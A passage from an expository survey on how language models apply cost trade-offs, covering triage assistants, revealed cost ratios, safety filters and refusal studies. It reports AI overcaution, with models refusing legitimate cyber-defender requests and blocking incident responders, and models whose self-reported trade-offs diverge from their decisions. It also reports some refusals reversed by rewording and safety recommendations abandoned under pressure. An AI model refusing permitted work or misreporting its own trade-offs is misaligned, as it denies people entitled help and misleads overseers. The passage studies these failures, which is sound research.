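Changing the training method helped only logistic regression, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain just included zero. The gain disappeared with less training data. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, helped about ten times as much as changing the training method.

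Logistic regression may gain from training on net benefit because it fits a single straight line to the log-odds. If the true relationship bends, the line has to be wrong somewhere, and training on net benefit can move the error away from the threshold. The results fit this explanation, since the gains were larger on datasets where XGBoost did much better than logistic regression, which suggests that a straight line fitted poorly. But a developer who can use a more flexible model should usually do that instead, and keep probabilities that work at any threshold.

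### Training a model to apply any stated costs

Smooth net benefit and fixed penalties each build in a single trade-off. Yamin and colleagues instead tried to teach language models a decision procedure that they could apply to any trade-off given in the prompt.

They turned records from 20 public datasets into short written cases, ten per dataset. The cases covered events such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, student dropouts and machine failures. Each case came with five pairs of costs.

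| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 83.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% |

They presented each pair in eight ways, or framings, which fell into four classes:

- **Protective action:** paying for an intervention, or buying insurance.
- **Hedging:** placing a bet, or buying a contract that pays out if the event happens.
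- **Certain or uncertain payment:** taking a flat fee instead of payment by results, or selling now instead of holding out for more.
- **Abstract ratio:** comparing the costs of the two errors, or the rewards for the two correct decisions.

The threshold never appeared in the prompt, and some framings make it easy to get wrong. If insurance costs 100 and covers a loss of 600, the cost ratio is 5, not 6, because an insured person still pays the 100 when the loss occurs and so ends up only 500 better off than an uninsured person.

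Before mentioning any costs, the researchers asked each model for the probability of the event five times and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence plus the costs, and it replied with both a probability and a decision. This let them measure two errors separately. **Belief distortion** is how far the probability moved once the costs appeared, after allowing for random variation between answers. **Belief-conditional decision error** is the share of decisions that contradict the probability given in the same reply.

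Suppose the cost ratio is 5 and a model first gives a probability of 12%. If it later gives 25% and acts, it has applied the ratio correctly to a distorted probability. If it still gives 12% and acts, it has misapplied the ratio. Both errors lead to the same decision, so scoring decisions alone would not reveal which step went wrong.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. When the models had to answer without reasoning, a quarter to a half of each model's decisions contradicted its stated probability, and larger models were hardly better. The costs also moved the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points.

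The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 15 of the datasets and kept five only for testing. Each training example paired the model's original probability with the decision that followed from it. One version of the training taught the model to give only the final answer, and the other taught it to write out the calculation first.

Answer-only training reduced both errors for every model. Belief distortion fell to between 2 and 12 points. Decision error was about as low on the new subjects as on familiar ones, but it rose with unfamiliar framings. When training left out a whole class of framings, 16% to 43% of decisions were still wrong.

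Training with written calculations gave the most coherent decisions. The three models that did best, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings. They had less to gain from training because asking them to reason step by step had already cut their errors to between 5% and 8%. With new classes of framing, three of the six models did worse after this training than their untrained versions did when asked to reason. They seem to have partly learned how to handle particular framings of the costs instead of the general rule.

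### When one of the costs is missing

A coherent decision needs both costs, so Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models would identify a missing one. In half the cases, they replaced the cost of a false positive, the cost of a false negative, or both with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In a case about a student at risk of dropping out, for example, the prompt included the cost of failing to help but replaced the cost of unnecessary help with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model should then give a probability, identify the missing cost and decline to make a decision.

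| System | Correctly identified what was missing, if anything | Also made the right decision when both costs were present |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answer only | 11% to 43% | At most 30% |
| Untrained, with reasoning or worked examples | At most 87% | About 70% for the larger models |
| Trained, answer only | 85% to 99.7% | 78% to 94% |
| Trained, with reasoning | 59% to 93% | Lower than answer-only training for every model |
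| Two trained models in sequence | Same as trained, answer only | 88% to 99% for five of the six |

Answer-only training was best for spotting a missing cost, but models trained this way still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of complete cases. The researchers therefore combined two models. The first stops if either cost is missing and otherwise passes the case to the second, which trained only on complete cases and writes out the calculation. The second model's error rate was 2% to 18%. The combination did slightly worse than answer-only training for the smallest Gemma model.

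The test made the task easier than it would be in practice, because every prompt asked whether there was enough information and listed the possible gaps as options. A deployed assistant would have to notice the gap without being asked. Always declining is stricter than necessary, because a rough cost ratio is often enough to decide. An emergency assistant cannot decline while someone waits for advice, so the hospital has to give it a default ratio to use when the instructions omit one.

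Coherence does not make a decision right, either. The training targets came from the models' own probabilities, not from actual outcomes. A model that gave every caller a 1% chance of an emergency and told them all to stay at home would be coherent at a ratio of 5.

### Dividing the work

The pair of models worked well because each had a single task. Where both costs are known, the hospital can go further and have a program compare the probability with the 16.7% threshold. One line of code does this reliably, whereas even the best trained models sometimes misapplied the costs. The hospital should ask the model for the probability in a conversation that does not mention costs, so that they cannot influence the answer, then recalibrate it on local cases before the program applies the threshold.

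This works for a decision that a program can isolate, such as whether a caller should come in. An assistant in conversation also makes many smaller choices, such as whether to ask about chest pain or how strongly to word a warning, and nobody extracts a probability for each one. For those choices, the hospital has to rely on a prompt or training.

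## Checking which trade-off an AI system follows

Suppose the hospital writes its cost ratio of 5 into the assistant's prompt. The assistant may apply that ratio, apply a different one, or ignore the instruction. The hospital can't tell which by counting the assistant's errors, because poor risk estimates can cause the same errors.

Economists separate beliefs from values by working backwards from people's choices, a method called revealed preference. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) uses this method to estimate a language model's **revealed cost ratio**, the ratio that best explains its decisions given its own probabilities.

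### Estimating the revealed cost ratio

For the emergency assistant, the test would go like this:

1. Describe a caller and ask for the probability of an emergency, without mentioning costs.
2. Start a new conversation, give the same description and ask whether the caller should go in. Because the conversations are separate, the stated probability cannot influence the advice.
3. Repeat both questions for many callers.
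4. Fit a curve showing how the chance of "go" rises with the model's probability.
5. Find the probability at which "go" and "stay" are equally likely, convert it to a cost ratio and compare that with the ratio in the prompt.

The curve comes from a logit choice model, which assumes that the model compares expected losses but with some random noise. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative and β the amount of noise. At probability p, going has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FP and staying has one of p × C_FN, so

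log-odds of "go" = [p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP] / β

This is a straight line in p, a + b × p, and ordinary logistic regression estimates a and b. The revealed threshold is −a/b, the same calculation that Mittman and colleagues used on doctors' prescriptions, and the revealed cost ratio is −(a + b)/a. If a is −2 and b is 12, the threshold is 16.7% and the ratio is 5, the ratio the hospital asked for. If a is −3 and b is 10, the threshold is 30% and the assistant behaves as though a missed emergency were only 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

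The decisions can be used to estimate only the ratio of the weights the assistant gives the two errors, not the weights themselves. Doubling both weights and the noise leaves the probability of each choice unchanged, so no number of decisions could distinguish the two cases. Another assistant might have an a of −4 and a b of 24. Its ratio is also 5, but it sends in a caller with a 25% risk 88% of the time instead of 73%. It may give both errors twice the weight or choose with half the noise, and the hospital doesn't need to know which.

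The test needs cases near the threshold. If the assistant gives every test caller a probability either below 5% or above 40%, and sends in only the second group, its decisions are consistent with any threshold between those figures, and so with any ratio from 1.5 to 19. An assistant that gives everyone the same advice reveals even less about its ratio.

### Is the stated probability the one the model acts on?

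The calculation relies on the probability the model gave in the first conversation. Suppose the model reports half of each probability it estimates but acts on the full estimate. If it sends in callers whose estimated probability is above 16.7%, the test will record a threshold of 8.3% and a ratio of 11 instead of 5. The hospital might conclude that the model was too cautious and lower the ratio in the prompt, which would make the model miss more emergencies.

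*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks. The sufficiency check compares patients to whom the model gives the same probability of illness, such as 20%. If those it diagnoses as ill are ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. The monotonicity check tests whether the model chooses to act more often as its stated probability rises.

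The researchers ran both checks on GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, using four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency check. The failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and the two GPT-5 settings, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Only Llama-4 Scout clearly failed the monotonicity check, and only on the fever cases.

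The assistant could pass both checks while deliberately misreporting, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. It could also pass with the halved probabilities, because halving keeps all the information and preserves the order of the patients. The hospital therefore also needs cases with known outcomes, so that it can count the assistant's errors.

Results for newer models are more reassuring. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, bets and decisions with stated costs. The cases concerned kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single belief about each case from a model's answers and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the best models, the probability given in response to one direct request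 had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that models' choices to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported.

Reasoning complicates the comparison, because a model can reach different probabilities for the same case on different attempts. Smolin and Wilder had DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B reason about each case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a case's probabilities. The probability from the first conversation may therefore differ from the one the model reaches while deciding.

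Random differences of this kind seem to barely affect the estimated ratio. In the revealed-preference study, Yamin and colleagues added noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five answers instead of using one changed the ratio by less than 2%. A consistent bias, such as halving the probabilities, is more dangerous because averaging does not remove it.

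### What models report about their own trade-offs

Asking the assistant what cost ratio it uses would be much simpler, and Yamin and colleagues tested whether the answer can be trusted. They used the same four model configurations and four tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in young children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the researchers estimated the cost of deferring as well as the costs of the two errors. They then calculated how many of the models' decisions each set of costs would have predicted.

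| Model | Decisions matching the costs it reported | Decisions matching the costs fitted to its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

For all the models, the stated weight on a missed diagnosis relative to a false alarm tended to be higher than the weight implied by their decisions. Asking about the harm of each error for a specific patient, instead of for the task in general, did not reliably reduce this gap. An assistant's statement that it weighs missed emergencies ten times as heavily as false alarms is therefore poor evidence that it does.

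The researchers scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they had used to fit them, which gave those costs an advantage. With only two ratios to fit, this advantage probably explains little of the largest gaps, but it could matter for Llama-4 Scout, where the gap is six points. A high match can also reveal little about how a model weighs the two errors. Some models deferred on almost every case, and a deferral cost near zero explains that behaviour well. On the diabetes cases, the fitted costs matched 99% of the decisions of GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and its reported costs matched none.

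The researchers also put target costs in the prompt and estimated the ratios again. Behaviour usually moved in the right direction, but often not far enough or too far, and sometimes it moved the wrong way. GPT-5 at high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short, Llama-4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

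"Near the target" is a fairly generous standard. A model meets it by moving between 80% and 120% of the distance from its starting ratio to its target on a logarithmic scale. If a model starts with a ratio of 2 and has a target of 8, any revealed ratio from about 6.1 to 10.6 counts. These ratios correspond to thresholds of 14% and 9%, so two assistants that both met the standard could give different advice to the same caller.

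When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability estimate, the fitted costs explained 85% to 100% of its decisions. Unexpectedly, the costs also changed, and the models acted as though deferring had a higher cost than before. A hospital that adds a risk score to its assistant's prompt may therefore also change the trade-off the assistant follows, and should test it again with the score included.

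### Why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies

In a triage study published in July 2026, Yamin and colleagues tried to determine whether ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues because of poor medical knowledge or a reluctance to send people to the emergency department. Yamin's team gave other models the same cases.

| System | Emergencies sent in | Other callers sent in unnecessarily |
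|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | About 10% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, at high reasoning | 94% to 100% | 12% to 28% |

The other three models caught far more emergencies than ChatGPT Health but also caused more unnecessary trips. Even the worst combination in their ranges, 94% of emergencies caught with 28% false alarms, would mean about 4 missed emergencies and 143 unnecessary trips in this test. ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and caused about 51 unnecessary trips. Avoiding 29 missed emergencies is worth the 92 extra trips if a missed emergency is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. A hospital that considers it 5 times as bad would therefore prefer any of the three models to ChatGPT Health.

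Like the other models, GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well (AUC 0.95 to 0.99). Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of the failure to the trade-off rather than to a lack of medical knowledge. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals did not increase.

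That last result is surprisingly good, because changing the trade-off normally adds some false alarms. If the change adds none, the ROC curve may be very steep at that point, or the default decisions may have made poor use of the model's own probabilities.

The researchers caution that the threshold cannot explain the whole gap, perhaps because ChatGPT Health did not apply any single trade-off consistently. They also could not reproduce the product, because the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact settings.

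Nobody has measured ChatGPT Health's revealed cost ratio, because the researchers had its decisions but not its probabilities and so placed those decisions on another model's curve. They did recover default ratios for 18 configurations of six models, including GPT-5-mini, and these moderately to strongly favoured avoiding missed emergencies. If GPT-5-mini's default ratio already favoured caution, the product's tendency to under-refer may have come from its instructions or from probabilities that were too low.

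The answer format may have contributed too, and it changed the miss rate in the test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. In the original test, ChatGPT Health chose between several levels of urgency, whereas the other models had to answer yes or no to whether immediate emergency care was needed. The high ranking scores are also based on only four emergency vignettes.

A larger analysis of 1,248 variants, 640 of them counted as emergencies, gave somewhat lower areas under the curve, from 0.86 to 0.94. But in 448 of those 640, clinicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department at once or a doctor within a day or two, so a system that recommended the doctor's visit was not clearly wrong. Together, these results make the trade-off a plausible explanation for much of the problem, though not the only one.

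### How well the triage models followed a stated ratio

The evidence on steering is stronger because it comes from comparing each model's decisions with its own probabilities, which doesn't depend on the clinical labels. Yamin and colleagues gave the models seven harm ratios, ranging from a missed emergency being 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral to the reverse, and told them to choose the decision with the lowest expected harm.

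| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models, with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models, with little or no reasoning | Stayed within a narrow range of thresholds |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved the right way but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios |

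For most models, a single threshold usually explained 80% to 100% of decisions. Stating the threshold instead of the ratio gave similar results. Smolin and Wilder gave three models equivalent instructions stated as a threshold, a pair of costs or a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the requested threshold, and the wording had little effect on its decisions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less closely, and their thresholds changed with the wording. Models were often more reluctant to act when acting meant placing a bet.

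### Mirror and coherence tests

In September 2026, Liu, Ding and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported a much less favourable result in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four models the records of 768 women and asked them to classify each woman's risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios in three wordings. The original wording compared "the cost" of the two errors, a second called one error more "costly" and a third called it more "serious".

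The **mirror test** checks whether a model responds to what the number means. Raising the harm of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push the model towards HIGH. Raising the harm of a false alarm from 2 to 20 times that of a missed case should push it towards LOW. A model that reacts only to the larger number will move in the same direction both times. The table gives some of the average changes in the log-odds of HIGH.

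| Model and wording | Missed cases become more costly (should be positive) | False alarms become more costly (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "costly" | +0.33 | +0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, "serious" | −0.42 | −0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, "serious" | −1.45 | +0.08 |

Only the first two rows pass. Llama-3.1-8B moved towards HIGH whichever error became worse, and Qwen-2.5-7B moved towards LOW in both cases. Qwen-2.5-32B passed with the original wording, but when the wording used "serious", it moved the wrong way on both sides.

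The **coherence test** checks whether the model's responses are in the right order across five ratios on each side, from 2 to 20. This catches a model whose responses are right at the two ends but out of order in between. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B again did well with the original wording, ordering their responses correctly on both sides for 78% and 85% of patients. Only these 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both tests.

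The count depends partly on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared ratios of 10 and 2 instead of 20 and 2, Llama-3.1-70B moved in the right direction on average under all three wordings. A model can also pass with a small response, because neither test measures the response's size. Raising the ratio from 2 to 20 should lower the threshold from 33% to 4.8%, but a model that lowered it only to 32% could pass.

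The researchers could also estimate a patient's risk from the models' internal activations about as well as a conventional prediction model could, and could tell which error the prompt had made worse. The models therefore had the information they needed but mostly did not combine it correctly. The evidence is weaker for which error was worse than for risk, since some of the signal in the early layers may just reflect the different words in the prompts.

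The Johns Hopkins results do not contradict the triage study. The four models date from 2024, are smaller than the leading models of 2026 and had to answer in one word without reasoning. In the triage study, several models also failed to follow the ratio when they could not reason. The two studies also asked different questions. The Johns Hopkins models were asked to classify diabetes risk. The probability of diabetes does not depend on how harmful a mistake would be, so ignoring those harms is partly defensible. The triage study asked for an action, which clearly should depend on them.

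The triage study is therefore the better guide to what a capable model can do when it has time to reason. But it used one main way of stating how harmful each kind of error is, and the Johns Hopkins study shows how much a small change in wording can matter. A hospital can't assume that a prompt that worked in a published test will still work after someone edits it.

### When vendor training limits the trade-off

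A model may also fail to follow a ratio because of how its vendor trained it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave four models 20 business dilemmas and sampled each answer 50 times. In one dilemma, tests of a food product show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the level, or stop and find the source. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Among the dilemmas where a model had usually chosen the option favoured by safety training without pressure, Park counted how often its usual choice switched to the other option.

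| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the safety-trained option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before vendor training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after vendor training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Neither GPT-5-mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed any recommendation about physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT-5-mini reversed its recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. A hospital's choice of vendor may therefore affect which of its decisions it can still adjust.

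Only the comparison between the two Llama versions isolates the effect of training, because they share the same underlying model. Part of the difference between them comes from how strongly each initially preferred the safety-trained option. Among the dilemmas that counted, the untrained version chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small influence could reverse its preference, while the trained version chose it 92% of the time.

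Park measures the size of the push needed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a model chooses an option with probability q, reaching an even split requires a shift of

−½ × ln(4 × q × (1 − q))

The distance to an even split is 0.51 when q is 90% and 1.61 when q is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to reverse. But the formula doesn't measure how far a prompt can move the model. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose the safety-trained option every time at first, yet one reversed 15 times and the other once.

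Resisting pressure is also different from ignoring a cost ratio. Park's prompts mentioned shareholders and bankruptcy but never said how many times worse one error was than the other. A model that weights the harm of contaminated food very heavily could be right to keep its recommendation. Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but testing three kinds of pressure does not show that no prompt would work.

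The study still gives a hospital a reason to test ratios in both directions. Asking an assistant to be more careful fits its safety training, but asking it to send fewer people to the emergency department may conflict with that training. A hospital may have good reason to ask for fewer visits if its emergency department is so full that unnecessary trips delay urgent care.

### A test protocol

The following procedure combines the methods of these studies and avoids some of their weaknesses. It assumes the hospital wants a ratio of 5.

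1. **Choose the cases.** Use many different vignettes, not many variants of a few, and include plenty with probabilities between about 5% and 40%. Have clinicians judge which ones are emergencies before anyone sees the assistant's answers.
2. **Ask for probabilities.** Ask several times per case, in conversations that do not mention costs, and average the answers.
3. **Ask for decisions.** Use new conversations with the assistant set up exactly as callers will meet it, including its full instructions and free-text answers. Have someone who does not know the stated ratio record each reply as "go", "stay" or "defer".
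4. **Vary the ratio and the wording.** Test the assistant with no ratio, then with ratios such as 0.2, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, each in at least three wordings. The ratio of 5 is the one the hospital needs, and the others show whether the assistant responds to the number.
5. **Estimate the revealed ratio.** Fit the choice model on half of the vignettes and check how well it predicts decisions on the other half. Compare this with always giving the assistant's most common answer. When calculating a confidence interval, resample whole vignettes, because variants of the same vignette are not independent.
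6. **Check direction, order and size.** The share of callers sent in should rise steadily with the ratio under every wording, and the revealed ratio should be close to the stated one.
7. **Count the errors.** Add the number of unnecessary trips to five times the number of missed emergencies. If the total is high although the revealed ratio is right, the probabilities are probably at fault.

Whether the revealed ratio is close enough to the specified one depends on how many callers the difference affects. A revealed ratio of 4 puts the threshold at 20% instead of 16.7%, so the advice changes mainly for callers between those figures.

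The same data can help explain odd behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health's advice shifted when family or friends described the symptoms differently. A hospital could give its assistant each case with and without a relative's reassurance and compare the probabilities and advice. If the probability falls, the assistant is treating the reassurance as evidence about the caller's condition. If only the advice changes, the reassurance has shifted the trade-off, which it should not do.

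An assistant that responds in the wrong direction, or only under one wording, should not apply the ratio itself. If its probabilities rank callers well, the hospital can apply a cutoff to them outside the assistant. If they do not, no ratio will make the advice safe. A pass applies only to the version and instructions tested, so the hospital should repeat the test after any update.

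## Refusals, safety filters and other decisions outside medicine

Most chatbots have to decide whether to answer a request at all, because a few of the people who ask how a piece of malware works want to use it. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add a filter, a separate program that blocks messages it classes as harmful. A model or a filter can reject a harmless request or accept a harmful one, so the clinical terms have direct counterparts here.

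| Clinical term | Emergency assistant | Refusal or filter |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The caller has an emergency | The request is harmful |
| Action | Send the caller in | Block the request |
| False positive | An unnecessary trip | A harmless request blocked |
| False negative | A missed emergency | A harmful request allowed |
| Default strategies | Send everyone, send no one | Block all, allow all |

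Blocking a harmful request prevents some damage, and blocking a harmless one costs somebody a useful answer. The threshold formula therefore becomes

p_t = value of the lost answer / (value of the lost answer + damage prevented)

The damage prevented is again the difference between the damage done if the request is answered and the damage done if it is blocked. If an attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine, blocking the request prevents little, however bad the attack would be.

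Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, states thresholds of this kind in words. Anthropic wants the model to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to pick the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. If the harm from one user's misuse is compared with the benefit to one legitimate user, these thresholds correspond to ratios of at least 999 and 999,999. With other tasks, Claude may help even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. That implies a threshold above 50% and a ratio below 1.

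For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately adjusted its filters' threshold, widening the "safety margin" so that a request has to look more clearly safe to get through, and accepted more false positives.

### How the share of harmful requests changes the result

Net benefit depends on the prevalence of harmful items, which may be 50% in a safety benchmark but below 1% in ordinary traffic. In a test in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini caught 80.6% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless ones. The table applies those error rates to 10,000 messages, counting an allowed harmful message as 10 times as bad as a blocked harmless one. This makes the exchange weight 1/10 and the threshold 9.1%.

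| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Net benefit of the filter | Net benefit of blocking all | Net benefit of allowing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,030 | 485 | 0.398 | **0.450** | 0 |
| 10% | 806 | 873 | **0.072** | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1% | 81 | 960 | −0.002 | −0.089 | **0** |
| 0.1% | 8 | 969 | −0.009 | −0.099 | **0** |

The filter is better than both allowing every message and blocking every message only if between 1.2% and 31.8% of messages are harmful. If 0.1% are harmful, it blocks 969 harmless messages for every 8 harmful ones it stops, which is worthwhile only if letting a harmful message through is at least 120 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

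The error rates stay fixed here because the developer installed a filter from a benchmark unchanged. A filter calibrated on the real traffic would give most messages a lower risk when harmful ones are rare. With a cutoff of 9.1%, it would then block fewer messages and, on average, do at least as well as either default.

### Over-flagging and under-flagging

Hu built Safety-Flag from seven existing benchmarks, taking about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. For example, Llama flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing, and OLMo did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

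Accuracy does not reveal such differences. Gemma-2-9B was right on 83% of items and gpt-4.1-mini on 85%, but Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%. On the benchmark, where half the items are harmful, Gemma is the better choice if a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of messages were harmful, a miss would have to be more than 122 times as bad for Gemma to be the better choice.

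Hu also calculated which of six open models has the lowest expected cost at five shares of harmful content and three cost ratios, but the comparison leaves out the default strategies of allowing everything and blocking everything. OLMo ranks first in five of the 15 combinations, but allowing everything has a lower expected cost in all five. With 1% harmful content and a cost ratio of 10, for example, OLMo's expected cost is 0.151 per item, against 0.100 with no filter. Gemma ranks first in one combination, where blocking everything has a slightly lower expected cost.

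Dedicated safety filters raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but some missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. Dividing each model's log-odds by a constant cut its calibration error to between a sixth and about a third of the original value. This correction leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it changes no decisions at that cutoff, and Hu concludes that the balance of errors depends on the choice of model. But a developer can also move the cutoff. If the model is as biased towards flagging as Llama, the developer would first have to recalibrate it on labelled cases, because dividing the log-odds does not remove that bias.

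*RISA* (2026) reports that changing a model's refusal threshold trades refusals of harmless requests against compliance with harmful ones, and that no single hand-picked threshold suits every model. However, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a larger audit, finds almost no correlation between the two errors across 21 models (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. Some models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety.

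### Refusals to cyber defenders

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 of the students' requests to three models from 2024. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them). They refused none of the requests about reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks.

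The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mentions from those requests and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers often make them.

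The refusal rates include vague answers and advice to consult a professional, which the researchers detected by matching phrases. Because the data contain no requests from attackers, a model that answered every request would have had a perfect score. The study therefore measures how often models refuse defenders, but not whether refusing prevents enough harm to justify this.

Newer models have the problem too. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. A false positive during an attack can do far more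 harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital, and a small company might not have had another model ready.

### Weighing attack against defence

Researchers at Irregular, an AI security company, propose a way to set refusal policies for such requests. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three frontier models refused a request and then carried out the same actions when the request had a different introduction. They therefore ignore the stated purpose and rate the technical content on five scales:

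- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the answer would complete.
- **Offensive risk:** how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer demonstrates.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often defenders make such a request.

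A developer then turns the ratings into a rule. The strictest example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Other rules use all five scales and can treat similar requests differently. For example, two of the rated requests are about making software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco Meraki network device. They have the same classification in standard catalogues of attack techniques. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users, so a rule could refuse it and allow the Windows request.

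In the terms of the threshold formula, contribution, risk and complexity estimate the damage that blocking would prevent. Benefit and frequency, again with complexity, estimate the value that blocking would destroy. If p is the share of requesters who are attackers, answering is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × value to a defender > p × damage by an attacker

The scales don't provide p, because they include how often legitimate users make a request but not how often attackers do. A request that 1,000 defenders make each day may be safe to answer if one attacker also makes it and unsafe if 1,000 attackers do. Linder and colleagues list the frequency of illegitimate use as a possible extension, but any decision requires some estimate of it. The ratings are also categories, so a developer who wants a cost ratio has to assign numbers to them, and the experts sometimes disagreed about the category.

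### Risk budgets

A developer can cap the share of harmful items among those the system allows, instead of specifying how bad each error is. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, study this kind of cap, called a risk budget, for filters that cannot pass a case to a human. The system allows as many items as it can within the budget and blocks the rest. They also apply the idea to search results, capping the share of relevant documents among those the system discards.

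With a 15% threshold, the system blocks every item with a risk of 15% or more. A 15% budget instead limits the average risk of all allowed items, so the system can allow a few messages that are probably harmful if it also allows many safe ones.

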